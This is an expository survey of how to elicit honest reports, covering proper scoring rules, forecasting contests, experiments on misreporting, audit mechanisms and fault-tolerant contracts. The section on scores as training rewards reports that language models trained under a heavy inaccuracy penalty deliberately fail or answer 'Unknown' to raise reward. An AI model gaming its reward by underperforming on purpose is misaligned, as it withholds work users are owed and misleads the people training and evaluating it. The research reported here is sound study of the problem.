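Everyone exaggerates by the same amount, whatever their competence. If k is also $100, the amount is 0.5, and Ann, Ben and Cal all claim 1. If k is $500, the amount is 0.1, so Cal claims 0.6, Ben 0.8 and Ann 1. The client can make the exaggeration as small as they like by raising k, but some remains for any finite k, because a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing.

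If the client knows b, she can subtract b/(2k) from each report and recover the truth. Even if the other clients do the same, workers have no reason to exaggerate more, because the subtraction reduces each worker's business by the same amount whatever he claims. Alternatively, she can charge workers b for each unit they claim, which cancels the benefit of a higher claim and makes honesty exactly optimal again.

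Subtraction fails near the top of the scale, because everyone whose competence is above 1 − b/(2k) claims 1. The client can avoid this by accepting claims above 1, which aren't valid probabilities, though the formula still works for them. With k at $500, a worker who never fails would claim 1.1. The fines also get larger, since a worker who claims 1.1 and fails owes $605.

The reports are harder to correct if b differs between workers and the client doesn't know each worker's b. If b can be anything from zero to $100 and k is $500, a report of 0.6 may come from an honest worker at 0.6 or from Cal. Her only remedy is to raise k. To be sure that no report is more than 0.05 too high, she needs a k of $1,000, and under limited liability she would have to add $1,000 to each worker's pay to cover the possible fines. The same arithmetic applies to the climate scientist advising on flood barriers,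 except that an adviser with property near the barrier has a negative b and reports too low.

The formula also assumes that the benefit rises steadily with the claim. If a report above some cut-off wins the worker a job, the benefit comes all at once, and how much he exaggerates depends on how far his honest report would be from the cut-off.

### A prize for the best score

Few organisations pay forecasters in proportion to their scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most forecasters outside the laboratory compete for rank. Netflix gave $1,000,000 to the team that best predicted how its users would rate films, and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of "superforecaster". One big prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is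 easier to pay out.

Awarding a prize to whoever scores highest destroys the incentive to be honest. Suppose Ann and Ben compete for such a prize under the score 2rs − r², and Ann has a 90% chance of succeeding at her task while Ben has a 70% chance at his. If both are honest, Ann scores 0.99 when she succeeds, and Ben can't score more than 0.91, so he wins only the 10% of the time that she fails. If he claims 0.95 instead, he scores 0.9975 when he succeeds, which is more than Ann can get by being honest, so he wins 70% of the time. His average score is lower, but he now cares only about winning the prize.

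Ann's best response is to claim still more. Both claiming 1 is an equilibrium, and their reports then carry no information. If a coin toss breaks ties, Ann wins 60% of the time.

The same thing happens when people forecast the same event. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. They found that such forecasters typically push their reports towards 0 or 1. This makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, though a decision maker who understands what they are doing can adjust for it. Witkowski and colleagues give a real example from Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning contests. Andrew Landgraf, who won its 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games,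 then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly best only if it uses randomness to pick its winner. Without randomness, a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some false reports must do as well as the truth.

Witkowski and colleagues' solution is a lottery in which each person's chance of winning is a proper score. To make the chances add up to 1, they borrow an idea from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which gives each forecaster their own score minus the average of everyone else's. Forecasters can't influence the average subtracted from their own score, so honesty stays optimal. Dividing each score by the total would also make the chances add up to 1, but the total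 depends on the outcome, so forecasters would shade their reports towards less likely outcomes.

For Ann and Ben, the client can first add 1 to each score and halve the result, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1. She then gives Ann a chance of winning equal to

½ + ½(Ann's score − Ben's score),

and Ben the rest. If both are honest, their expected scores are 0.905 and 0.745, so Ann wins 58% of the time. Claiming 0.95 would now lower Ben's chance by about 1.6 percentage points. The client picks the abler worker slightly less often than in the contest where both claim 1, but she also learns how able each of them is.

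A 58% chance of choosing the better worker is low, but Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, when two people forecast a single event, no other honest mechanism is more likely to pick the more accurate one. With many independent events, the organiser can do better by running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of choosing the most accurate forecaster then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Frongillo and Waggoner mention a later mechanism that needs fewer events but is only approximately truthful.

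### How people respond to a score

Ann, Ben and Cal care only about their average pay, but many people also dislike risk, and this changes what they report. Under 2rs − r², the difference between pay for success and pay for failure is 2r, so a cautious worker can reduce the risk by reporting a lower chance of success. Under the symmetric rule the difference is 2r − 1, so the safest report is 0.5.

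Economists have tried to solve this problem by using the score to set the probability of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of a payment. Hossain and Okui proposed this method, the *binarized scoring rule*, in 2013. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize should report honestly, however they feel about risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report truthfully when a scoring rule rewards it. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh, on screen, the chance that the computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, and then asked them to report it. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. The students had no outside reason to lie, and all of them read that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning.

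The experimenters varied how much else the students knew about the payments. One group saw the exact chances of winning for any report they considered. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third got no figures, and a fourth got only a verbal description of how the draw worked. The last group started without figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Each group had about 60 students.

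| What the students knew | False reports overall | When the true chance was 0.5 | When it was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% |

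Students who saw the exact chances gave more false reports than those who saw no figures, and the calculator removed only part of the difference. Among those who had the exact chances but no calculator, 85% gave at least one false report, and the average false report was off by about 17 percentage points. When the true chance was not 0.5, false reports tended to move towards 0.5, except in the group that saw no figures.

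The payments help explain why. If the true chance of red is 0.8, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 0.7 wins 91% and 51% of the time, respectively. Losing 5 percentage points on red to gain 15 on blue looks like a good trade to a student who doesn't weigh the two by their likelihood. But it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, an expected loss of only 8 cents on an $8 prize. A report of 0.6 still wins 80% of the time.

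Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the misreporting, since Danz and colleagues measured the students' risk attitudes separately and found that they did not predict who misreported. In another test, they offered 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for any belief, and most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. The ordinary quadratic rule, which pays in money, did no better. When the true chance was not 0.5, 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw the figures, and 25.6% when they did not.

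The problem also affects what people say about their own ability. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men and women add numbers against the clock and then estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. When participants were not given figures on the incentives, men put their chance about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they were given the figures, the gap was about 4 points and not statistically significant, so a researcher who used only this second method would have concluded that the men were no more confident than the women.

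These students had nothing to gain by looking competent, so the experiment doesn't show how Cal would behave with $40 at stake. It does show that a small penalty for small errors does little to keep reports accurate, even when people have no reason to misreport. Under the client's score of $100 times 2rs − r², overstating by 0.1 costs only $1.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions with stronger incentives. The client could offer a bet that pays the worker $40 if the job succeeds and costs him $60 if it fails. A worker gains on average by accepting only if his competence is above 0.6. Ben, who is just 0.1 above that cut-off, gains $10 on average, while Cal, who is 0.1 below it, loses $10. The client learns only whether each worker is above or below 0.6, which is enough for many decisions.

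### Scores as training rewards

Developers of language models face a version of the client's problem when they train models to reason by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its answers earn more reward. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives the straight line G(p) = p, so a model's stated confidence has no effect on its reward. Models trained this way tend to be overconfident.

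In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state a confidence r with each answer and trained it on the reward s − (r − s)², where s is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward equals 2rs − r². They prove that it is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. In one experiment they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions with some of the relevant passages removed. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.37 under the usual reward and 0.03 under the new one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics problems the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

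The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the average error was 0.46 under the usual reward and 0.21 under the new one. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over many confidence thresholds, much as Cal's tickets add up bets at many prices. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses this reward, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a strictly proper score as the standard way to train a model to state its confidence.

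The bonus for correct answers is essential. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on the symmetric score alone, without the bonus. The model got almost nothing right on easy mathematics problems, where the usual reward gave 95.4% accuracy. The logarithmic score alone gave the same result. When they included the bonus but doubled the penalty for inaccuracy (k = 2), accuracy on one set of reading questions fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. This fits the theory, under which failing deliberately raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is below 0.5. Some of the model's responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

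The theory does not predict when training will lead a model to this strategy. With the same doubled penalty, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems barely changed, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. On another set, accuracy fell to almost zero, even on easy problems that the model had been getting right about half the time. With k = 1, accuracy on all these problems stayed close to its level under the usual reward.

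## Auditing some of the reports

A scoring rule needs an outcome from every worker. Suppose the client can only get one by testing the worker under supervision, and each test takes time and money. She would like to test a few workers and pay the rest based on their reports alone. How many she must test depends on how large a fine she can threaten and how much she is willing to overpay.

Meir and colleagues work out this trade-off for a principal who wants to pay each worker exactly $100 times p. They call a payment rule valid if it meets three requirements:

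- Honesty is at least weakly dominant, so no worker can gain by lying, whatever the others report.
- An honest worker always gets at least p (in units of $100), and not just on average.
- No payment is below −ξ, where ξ is the largest fine.

They insist on full pay for honest workers because some people will misreport under any rule, by mistake or because they don't see why honesty pays, and honest workers shouldn't lose pay as a result.

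A valid rule can still be costly, depending on what share of workers the principal audits and how much she overpays. She can avoid overpaying by auditing everyone, or avoid auditing by paying everyone $100.

### A cutoff for audits

Meir and colleagues' solution, the *monotone-cutoff* mechanism, starts with a cutoff γ. A worker who claims γ or less gets γ, and the client doesn't audit him. If he claims some r above γ, she audits him with probability

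q = (r − γ)/(r + ξ).

He gets r if she doesn't audit him or if the audit confirms his claim. If the audit returns any other number, he pays the fine ξ.

A worker who falsely claims some r above γ therefore expects

(1 − q)r − qξ = r − q(r + ξ) = r − (r − γ) = γ.

A false claim at or below the cutoff also pays γ, so no lie is worth more than γ. An honest worker gets the larger of γ and p, and so never does worse than a liar.

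With γ = 0.5 and no fines, the three workers fare as follows.

| | Chance of an audit, if honest | Pay, if honest | Expected pay from claiming 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (0.9) | 44% | $90 | $90 |
| Ben (0.7) | 29% | $70 | $50 |
| Cal (0.5) | 0% | $50 | $50 |

If Cal claims 0.9, he has a 56% chance of avoiding an audit and collecting $90, which is worth $50 on average. If he claims 1, he has a 50% chance of collecting $100, which is also worth $50 on average. The client pays $210 in total, as she wanted, and carries out 0.73 audits on average.

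She can audit less by raising the cutoff or the fine.

| Cutoff γ | Average audits, no fine | Average audits, $100 fine | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.22 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.33 | $0 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.11 | $20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | $60 |

With a fine of $900 and a cutoff of 0.5, she would audit Ann 4% of the time and Ben 2%. A cutoff below 0.5 would only add audits, because Cal is the least able of the three. But if some workers had no chance of succeeding, any cutoff above zero would overpay them. Meir and colleagues prove that, under limited liability, the principal can then avoid overpaying only by auditing everyone.

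They also apply the rule to American tax brackets from 2013. A taxpayer's "competence" is the share of income left after tax, so everyone would like to claim a low bracket, and the tax office takes the whole income of anyone it catches cheating. With a cutoff of 0.6, the office collects everything it is owed by auditing 30% of taxpayers. With a cutoff of 0.75, which caps the tax rate at 25%, it audits only 14.6%, and the average taxpayer keeps an extra 0.3% of income. The share of revenue lost would be larger, because this average counts every taxpayer equally and the loss comes entirely from people in the top brackets.

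For a home exam with scores distributed like those of the SAT, the American college admissions test, they find that retesting 20% of students keeps the average excess credit below 5% of the grade. The rule does better when scores are close together, because a cutoff near the bottom of the range then leaves little to audit.

Honesty is optimal at any cutoff, so the client needs to know how competence is distributed only to choose a good one. If she doesn't know the distribution but has many workers, she can set each worker's cutoff from the other workers' reports. A worker can't influence his own cutoff, so he still has no reason to lie. Meir and colleagues show that with n workers this adds at most 1/n to the average overpayment and requires no extra audits. With 100 students, that is at most one point on a 100-point exam.

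### Ties, commitments and mistakes

Cal gets $50 on average whether he is honest or not. So does anyone else at or below the cutoff, and these are the workers with the most room to exaggerate. As with flat pay, honesty is only weakly optimal for them.

Slightly more auditing fixes this. If the client keeps the cutoff at 0.5 but audits higher claims with probability (r − 0.45)/r, a lie above the cutoff pays $45 on average. Cal now loses $5 by claiming 0.9, and the average number of audits rises from 0.73 to 0.86. Workers below the cutoff still don't care which number they give as long as it is 0.5 or less, so the client learns only that they are no better than 0.5.

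*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) builds a similar margin into a regulator's audits, and points out that the regulator must be bound to carry them out. Once she expects every report to be honest, she has no reason to pay for an audit, because she expects to learn nothing new from it. Workers who foresee that she will skip it will lie. The client therefore needs a way to commit to auditing, such as a published audit rate that outsiders can check.

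She also needs enough capacity for the audits that a lie would trigger, not just for those she expects when everyone is honest. Suppose she can carry out only one audit, and scales the audit rates down whenever they add up to more than 1. If Cal claims 0.9, the three workers' rates add up to 1.17, so his falls from 44% to 38% and his lie pays $56. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies both a principal with a hard limit like this and one who can buy as many audits as she likes.

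The rule also makes no allowance for honest error. If Ben sincerely believes that his competence is 0.72, he expects about $72 but will average only $50, the same as a liar, because any audit will contradict him.

### Why no valid rule does better

Meir and colleagues give a short proof that for every valid rule there is a cutoff rule that requires no more auditing and no more overpayment, whatever the distribution of competence.

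In any valid rule, the penalty for a false report can be raised to the maximum, ξ, without changing honest workers' pay or making lying more attractive. A liar's expected pay then depends only on his claim, since an audit costs him ξ whatever his true competence. Let γ be the most that any lie can earn.

Honesty is optimal, so every honest worker must get at least γ. He must also get at least p. The rule therefore overpays by at least as much as the cutoff rule with the same γ, which pays exactly the larger of γ and p.

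Now consider a claim of r above γ. The client must pay at least r if she doesn't audit it, because the worker may be telling the truth. A liar who makes this claim therefore expects at least (1 − q)r − qξ, and by definition this can't exceed γ. Rearranging gives

q ≥ (r − γ)/(r + ξ),

so the rule must audit at least as often as the cutoff rule.

The argument assumes that the client pays honest workers in full when she doesn't audit them. Suppose instead that she only has to pay Ann $90 on average. She could audit claims of 0.9 10% of the time, paying $400 if the audit confirms the claim and $55.56 if there is no audit. Ann expects $40 + $50 = $90, while Cal expects only $50 from the same claim. A large reward for proven honesty can replace a fine, but Ann would get only $55.56 nine times out of ten.

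### When the audit is noisy

So far an audit has revealed p exactly. Suppose instead that an audit is a single trial job, with a score s of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score never equals Ann's honest report of 0.9, so every audit contradicts her. Under the cutoff rule with γ = 0.5 and no fines, she would get $90 when she is not audited and nothing otherwise, for an average of $50, which is no more than she would earn by lying.

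With noisy audits, the client can't be sure that anyone has lied, so Meir and colleagues relax the requirement on honest pay. An honest worker must still get at least p if the client doesn't audit him, but he may get less after an audit as long as his expected pay overall is at least p.

She might try paying r to the workers she doesn't audit and the proper score 2rs − r² to those she does. If she audits a fraction q of workers at random, the unaudited payment acts like an outside stake in a high claim, and each worker's best report is

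p + (1 − q)/(2q).

If she audits half of the reports, everyone exaggerates by 0.5, and Ann, Ben and Cal all claim 1. Even if she audits 90%, they exaggerate by almost 0.06.

Auditing higher claims more often doesn't fix this scheme. Suppose a worker who always fails claims some small x. He gains x if she doesn't audit him and loses only x² if she does. To deter him, she must audit with probability at least 1/(1 + x), which is close to 1 when x is small. Larger claims need at least as much auditing, so Meir and colleagues conclude that she has to audit everybody.

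Their alternative is to choose the payments and audit rates together, so that a worker's expected pay, averaged over whether he faces an audit, is a proper score. In the simplest version, the *linear verification* mechanism, the client audits a claim of r with probability r. She pays ¼ + r without an audit and 2s − ¾ after one. A worker of competence p expects

r(2p − ¾) + (1 − r)(¼ + r) = ¼ + 2rp − r² = ¼ + p² − (r − p)².

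This is the earlier quadratic score plus a constant, so honesty is strictly best. The ¼ keeps honest pay from falling below p. Deliberate failure is unprofitable because a better score always brings more money.

The payment after an audit doesn't depend on the claim. A worker who claims more gets paid more if he isn't audited, but is more likely to be audited. If Ann is honest, she has a 10% chance of not being audited, in which case she gets $115. If she is audited, she gets $125 if she succeeds and owes $75 if she fails. On average Ann gets $106, Ben $74 and Cal $50, which is $20 more in total than the client wanted to pay. The client still carries out 2.1 of the three audits on average.

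The *polynomial verification* mechanism extends this idea. The client chooses a whole number κ and a fraction θ, and audits a claim of r with probability θr^(1/κ). She sets the payments so that an honest worker expects

p^(1 + 1/κ) + κ^κ/(κ + 1)^(κ+1).

With κ = 1 and θ = 1 this is the linear mechanism. As κ grows, expected pay approaches p and the overpayment disappears. Lowering θ reduces the number of audits without affecting expected pay. But the largest fine is

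1/(κθ^(κ+1)) − κ^κ/(κ + 1)^(κ+1),

which grows rapidly as θ falls.

With κ = 2 and θ = ½, the client carries out 1.25 audits on average and overpays by about $14, both less than with the linear mechanism. But the workers face much more risk. Ann has a 53% chance of avoiding an audit and getting about $295. If the client audits her, she owes $85 even if she succeeds, and $385 if she fails. Her average payment is still about $100, but what she gets now depends mostly on whether she is audited. A worker who dislikes risk could reduce it by claiming less.

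Meir and colleagues don't know whether these mechanisms are the best for noisy audits. They conjecture that under limited liability no mechanism does better than a simple mixture, in which the client tests some workers at random and pays everyone else $100 regardless of what they say. If she tested Ann, Ben and Cal half the time, she would overpay by about $45 on average. With exact audits and no fines, she had to audit less than half as much and didn't overpay. On the SAT scores, exact audits without fines outperformed the polynomial mechanism with fines of up to four times the top grade.

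### When the principal knows the mix

A principal who knows exactly how many workers are at each level of competence, but not which ones, can do without audits even if they are noisy. Suppose the client knows that one of her three workers is at 0.9, one at 0.7 and one at 0.5. If two people claim 0.9, at least one of them is lying.

Under Meir and colleagues' *histogram* mechanism, she counts the claims at each level. If any level has more claims than it should, she audits everyone who claimed the highest such level. These workers get a nearly linear proper score, so an honest one still averages about p. Everyone else gets the amount they claimed. She also adds a small bonus ε to every payment, which keeps all payments above zero.

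If everyone is honest, the counts match and the client audits nobody. With ε = 0.1, Cal gets $60 when he is honest. If he alone claims 0.9, the client audits him and Ann, and he averages about $58.

No other equilibrium exists. No worker understates, because he would lose more by doing so than he could lose in an audit. If anyone overstates, some level is the highest one falsely claimed. The workers who belong at that level all claim it, since they don't understate and overstating would mean a higher false claim. The false claim therefore gives that level too many claims, so the client audits the liar, who would have done better to be honest.

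Honesty is not a dominant strategy, though. If Ben claims 0.9, the client audits him and Ann. Cal can then claim 0.7 in Ben's place and collect $80 without being audited. These claims are not an equilibrium, because Ben does better by returning to 0.7, and the client then audits Cal.

Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism because a principal rarely knows the exact mix. A small mistake about the mix can destroy the honest equilibrium. If Ben's competence is 0.5 but the client still expects one worker at 0.7, either he or Cal can claim that place and get $80 with no risk of an audit. The incentive is also weak, as Cal's loss of about $2 shows. It gets weaker if the client shrinks the bonus to save money, because she then has to make the score even closer to a straight line.

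### Other principals who audit

Economists have studied costly audits since Townsend (1979) asked, in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, why so many loans promise a fixed repayment. In one reading of his model, an investor funds a firm, and only the firm can see its returns unless someone pays for an audit. The two sides want to share risk and can agree on any payments. The firm is tempted to understate its returns, so only low reports are audited. If the contract can't use random audits, the best arrangement is a fixed repayment, with an audit only if the firm declares that it can't pay. This looks like ordinary debt with bankruptcy. An insurance policy with a deductible works the same way, since the insurer investigates only when the customer files a claim.

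Townsend also showed that random audits can do better. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies a principal who wants to collect as much as she can from someone whose wealth she doesn't know. In the efficient schemes, she audits at random, less often when the person reports more wealth, and gives rebates after an audit. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) explains that she should give rebates without an audit only once the rebates after an audit are as large as her funds allow. Rebates without an audit also attract liars, who can't collect a rebate that depends on passing an audit. The $400 reward for Ann used the same principle.

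A seller can also use rewards if it learns the buyer's true value after the sale. *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection* (Bayrak and Bichler, 2025) describes an auction by Alaei and colleagues in which the seller holds the buyer's bid as a deposit and returns part of it if the bid proves accurate. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller earns about 0.38 on average, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price.

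Other principals have no money to offer. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider a principal with one prize, such as a grant or a job at a fixed salary, which every applicant wants. She wants to give it to the applicant who will use it best, and can check any applicant's claim exactly, at a cost. Her best rule has a favoured applicant and a threshold, and it compares applicants by their net claims, meaning each claim minus the cost of checking it. If no other applicant's net claim exceeds the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the prize without a check. Otherwise she checks the applicant with the highest net claim, and awards the prize if the claim is true.

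Suppose a check costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.6 and Ben is the favourite. Ann's claim of 0.9 is worth 0.8 after the cost, which is above the threshold, so the client checks her and gives her the job. Without Ann, Cal's 0.5 would fall below the threshold and Ben would get the job unchecked. Cal can't win by lying, because he never gets the job without a check. Ben can't either, because he gets it unchecked only when the others' claims are low, whatever he says himself. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that an applicant is more likely to be the favourite if he costs more to check.

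The principal in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, learns the winner's true value for free, but only after awarding the prize, and can then take back only a fraction c of it. If she gives the prize to whoever makes the highest claim, everyone claims the maximum, because an applicant of low ability has almost no chance of winning honestly and would keep part of the prize if he won by lying. To keep applicants honest, she must give the least able applicant at least 1 − c times the most able applicant's chance of winning. If she can recover 40% of the prize, the least able applicant's chance must be at least 60% of the most able applicant's. Bayrak and Bichler note that Li (2020) combined limited penalties of this kind with costly checks.

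Carroll and Egorov (2017), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, study an employer who wants to know several of a candidate's skills but can test only one. She can't set his pay, which depends on how able he seems. Suppose he wants to maximise her estimate of his total skill, and his skill is 0.9 in mathematics and 0.3 in coding. She asks for the ratio of the two, and he honestly answers 3 to 1. She then tests his mathematics with probability ¾ and his coding with probability ¼. Whichever she tests, she can use the ratio to work out the other and get the true total of 1.2.

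If he claims that the two skills are equal, she tests each half the time. After a mathematics test she thinks the total is 1.8, and after a coding test, 0.6. The average is again 1.2, so he neither gains nor loses by lying, like Cal at the cutoff. Carroll and Egorov prove that the employer can learn everything with one random test if each skill adds less to the candidate's payoff the better he is at the others, but not if each skill adds strictly more. In an example with noisy tests, she never learns everything, but she comes as close as she likes when the noise is small enough.

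## When the report decides who gets the work

Often the client has one job and several people who want it, and she asks for reports to choose among them. A high claim then brings the job as well as the pay, which seems to give candidates another reason to exaggerate. She can remove that reason by setting the right price for the job.

Suppose the job is worth $100 to the client if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that it costs the workers nothing to do. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, start with the obvious rule, which is to hire whoever claims the highest chance of success and pay them a fixed sum, say $50, if the job succeeds. Cal never gets the job if he is honest, but if he claims a 100% chance, he risks nothing and may get a job that pays him $25 on average. Ann and Ben reason the same way, so everyone claims 100% and the client has to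 draw lots. The job then succeeds 70% of the time, whereas Ann would have succeeded 90% of the time.

When workers differ only in their costs, economists have a standard remedy, the second-price or Vickrey auction. Each worker names a cost, and the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid. If the two lowest bids are $30 and $40, the winner is paid $40. A worker's bid affects whether he wins but not how much he is paid if he does, so he has no reason to misstate his cost. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends the idea to other decisions by paying each participant the amount by which his presence benefits everyone else.

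That formula fails here. Ann raises the client's expected value from the $70 Ben would provide to $90, so she gets $20. But the $90 comes from Ann's own claim, and if she claims 1, she gets $30. If Ann is honest and Cal claims 1, he gets $10 for a job he has a 50% chance of failing. In the auction over costs, a worker's private information affected only himself. Here his competence also affects what the client gets, and the formula pays him for value he only says he will provide.

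### Paying for the result instead of the claim

The repair that Porter and colleagues propose is to put the outcome where the winner's claim was. The winner gets

V(s − r₂),

where V is the value of a success to the client, s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and r₂ is the second-highest claim. The others get nothing. With V at $100, the contracts look like this:

| | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Expected pay |
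|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins honestly, against Ben's 0.7 | $30 | −$70 | $20 |
| Ben exaggerates to beat Ann's 0.9 | $10 | −$90 | −$20 |
| Cal exaggerates to beat Ann's 0.9 | $10 | −$90 | −$40 |

A winner of competence p expects a payoff of V(p − r₂), which is positive exactly when p exceeds r₂, the highest competence any rival reports. His own report affects whether he wins but not r₂, so he does best to win when p is above r₂ and lose when it is below. Reporting p honestly achieves this whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

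The client has in effect sold the job. Ann pays $70 for it and keeps the $100 if she succeeds. The client ends up with $70 either way, and Ann bears all the risk. If Ann had no rivals, r₂ would be zero and she would keep the whole value of the job. The client could prevent that by setting a minimum price, but then the job might go undone.

There are also dishonest equilibria. Suppose Cal claims 1 while Ann and Ben claim 0. Cal gets the job, pays nothing and expects to earn $50. If Ann also claims 1 and wins the draw, she has to pay $100 for a job worth $90 to her. So nobody gains by deviating alone, and the least able worker gets the job. But Ann and Ben have no good reason to claim 0, since an honest claim would never earn them less.

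Costs fit into the same contract. The client hires the worker with the highest expected surplus, which is V times the claimed chance of success minus the claimed cost. She pays the winner V if the job succeeds and charges him the second-highest surplus whatever happens. In an example from Porter and colleagues, V is 210:

| | Cost | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
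| Worker 2 | 100 | 1 | 110 |
| Worker 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

Worker 3 gets the job, although he is neither the cheapest nor the most reliable. He receives 210 − 110 = 100 if he succeeds and pays 110 if he fails. After his cost of 60 he expects 19, which is how much more surplus he produces than worker 2 would have. If worker 2 had outbid him by understating her cost, she would have received 81 for work that costs her 100.

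### How the contract relates to scoring rules

When Ann knows that Ben will claim 0.7, any claim above 0.7 earns her the same. The contract gives her a strict incentive to claim exactly 0.9 only if she is unsure what Ben will claim.

Suppose the best rival claim, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A worker who claims r gets the job when x is below r, and then earns s − x in units of V. Averaging over x gives

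rs − r²/2 = ½(2rs − r²).

This is half the quadratic score that the client could have paid to every worker. If Cal claims 0.9, he loses half of (0.9 − 0.5)², or $8 when V is $100. The contract works like the tickets that Schlag and colleagues use to explain the quadratic score, except that Cal faces a single random price and buys if it is below his report.

Different beliefs about the rivals give different proper scoring rules. An honest worker's expected pay rises with his competence at a rate equal to his chance of getting the job. That chance also rises with his competence, so his expected pay is convex, as it must be under any proper rule. The penalty for a misreport depends on how likely a rival's claim is to fall between the worker's true competence and his report. If Ann is sure that no rival is above 0.8, she loses nothing by claiming 1.

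A client with a single applicant can draw the price at random herself, but she then has to leave the job undone if the price is above the applicant's claim. With real rivals, somebody always does the job, and she needs to see the outcome of only that person's work.

### Losses and linked tasks

Ann will owe $70 one time in ten. The client can't waive the charge, because the winner would then get $100 for a success and nothing for a failure, and everyone would claim 1 again. She could give every worker, hired or not, enough to cover the largest charge that worker could face. That comes to $250 for a job worth $90 on average, with $70 going to Ann and $90 each to Ben and Cal. Porter and colleagues reject a similar fix because it makes the payments unacceptably high, and say they don't know how to minimise the workers' risk.

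The client can use the contract for several separate jobs by running it once for each. It becomes expensive when the jobs are worth something only together. Suppose a project is worth $300 if both of its parts get done and nothing otherwise. Only Ann can do the first part and only Ben the second, and both are certain to succeed at no cost. The client would get nothing without Ann, so the rule pays her the full $300. It pays Ben $300 for the same reason, so the client pays $600 in total and loses $300.

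Porter and colleagues prove that no other rule avoids this while keeping honesty dominant, assigning the work efficiently and never making an honest worker expect a loss. Suppose that each part might cost its worker either nothing or $200. If Ann's part costs $200 and Ben's costs nothing, the project is still worth doing, so Ann must get at least $200. She must also get at least $200 when both parts cost nothing, because otherwise she would claim that hers costs $200. The same goes for Ben, so when both parts cost nothing, the client pays at least $400 for a $300 project.

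If one task can't start until another succeeds, honesty may no longer be a dominant strategy. Suppose a parcel is worth $20 to the client if it arrives. One courier can carry it halfway and a second can carry it the rest of the way. Each leg costs $1 and succeeds half the time. The first courier could also take the parcel the whole way by another road, but would succeed only 10% of the time. The client does best to use both couriers. The second gets $18 if the parcel arrives and pays $2 if it doesn't, and so expects to earn $2.50 after costs.

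But suppose the first courier always loses parcels but claims a 50% success rate. The second then pays $2 every time without ever seeing a parcel. She would do better to claim that she can't do her leg, so that the client uses the other road. So her best report depends on whether the first courier has told the truth.

Porter and colleagues therefore settle for an *ex post equilibrium*, in which each worker does best by being honest as long as the others are honest, however able the workers turn out to be. This is weaker than dominance but stronger than a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because workers don't need beliefs about each other's competence. The client achieves it by basing each worker's pay on what all the workers actually accomplish.

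The client may still lose money under this rule, and so may the workers. Both risks are smaller if she can check the workers' costs afterwards. She can then reimburse each worker and add a small share of the project's net value, perhaps 1%. Every worker then wants that value to be as high as possible, and so wants the client to have accurate figures. The client keeps nearly all of the value, and the workers' possible losses are small. But the incentive to be honest is also small. With a 1% share, a lie that reduces the project's value by $50 costs the liar only 50 cents, which a modest outside stake could outweigh.

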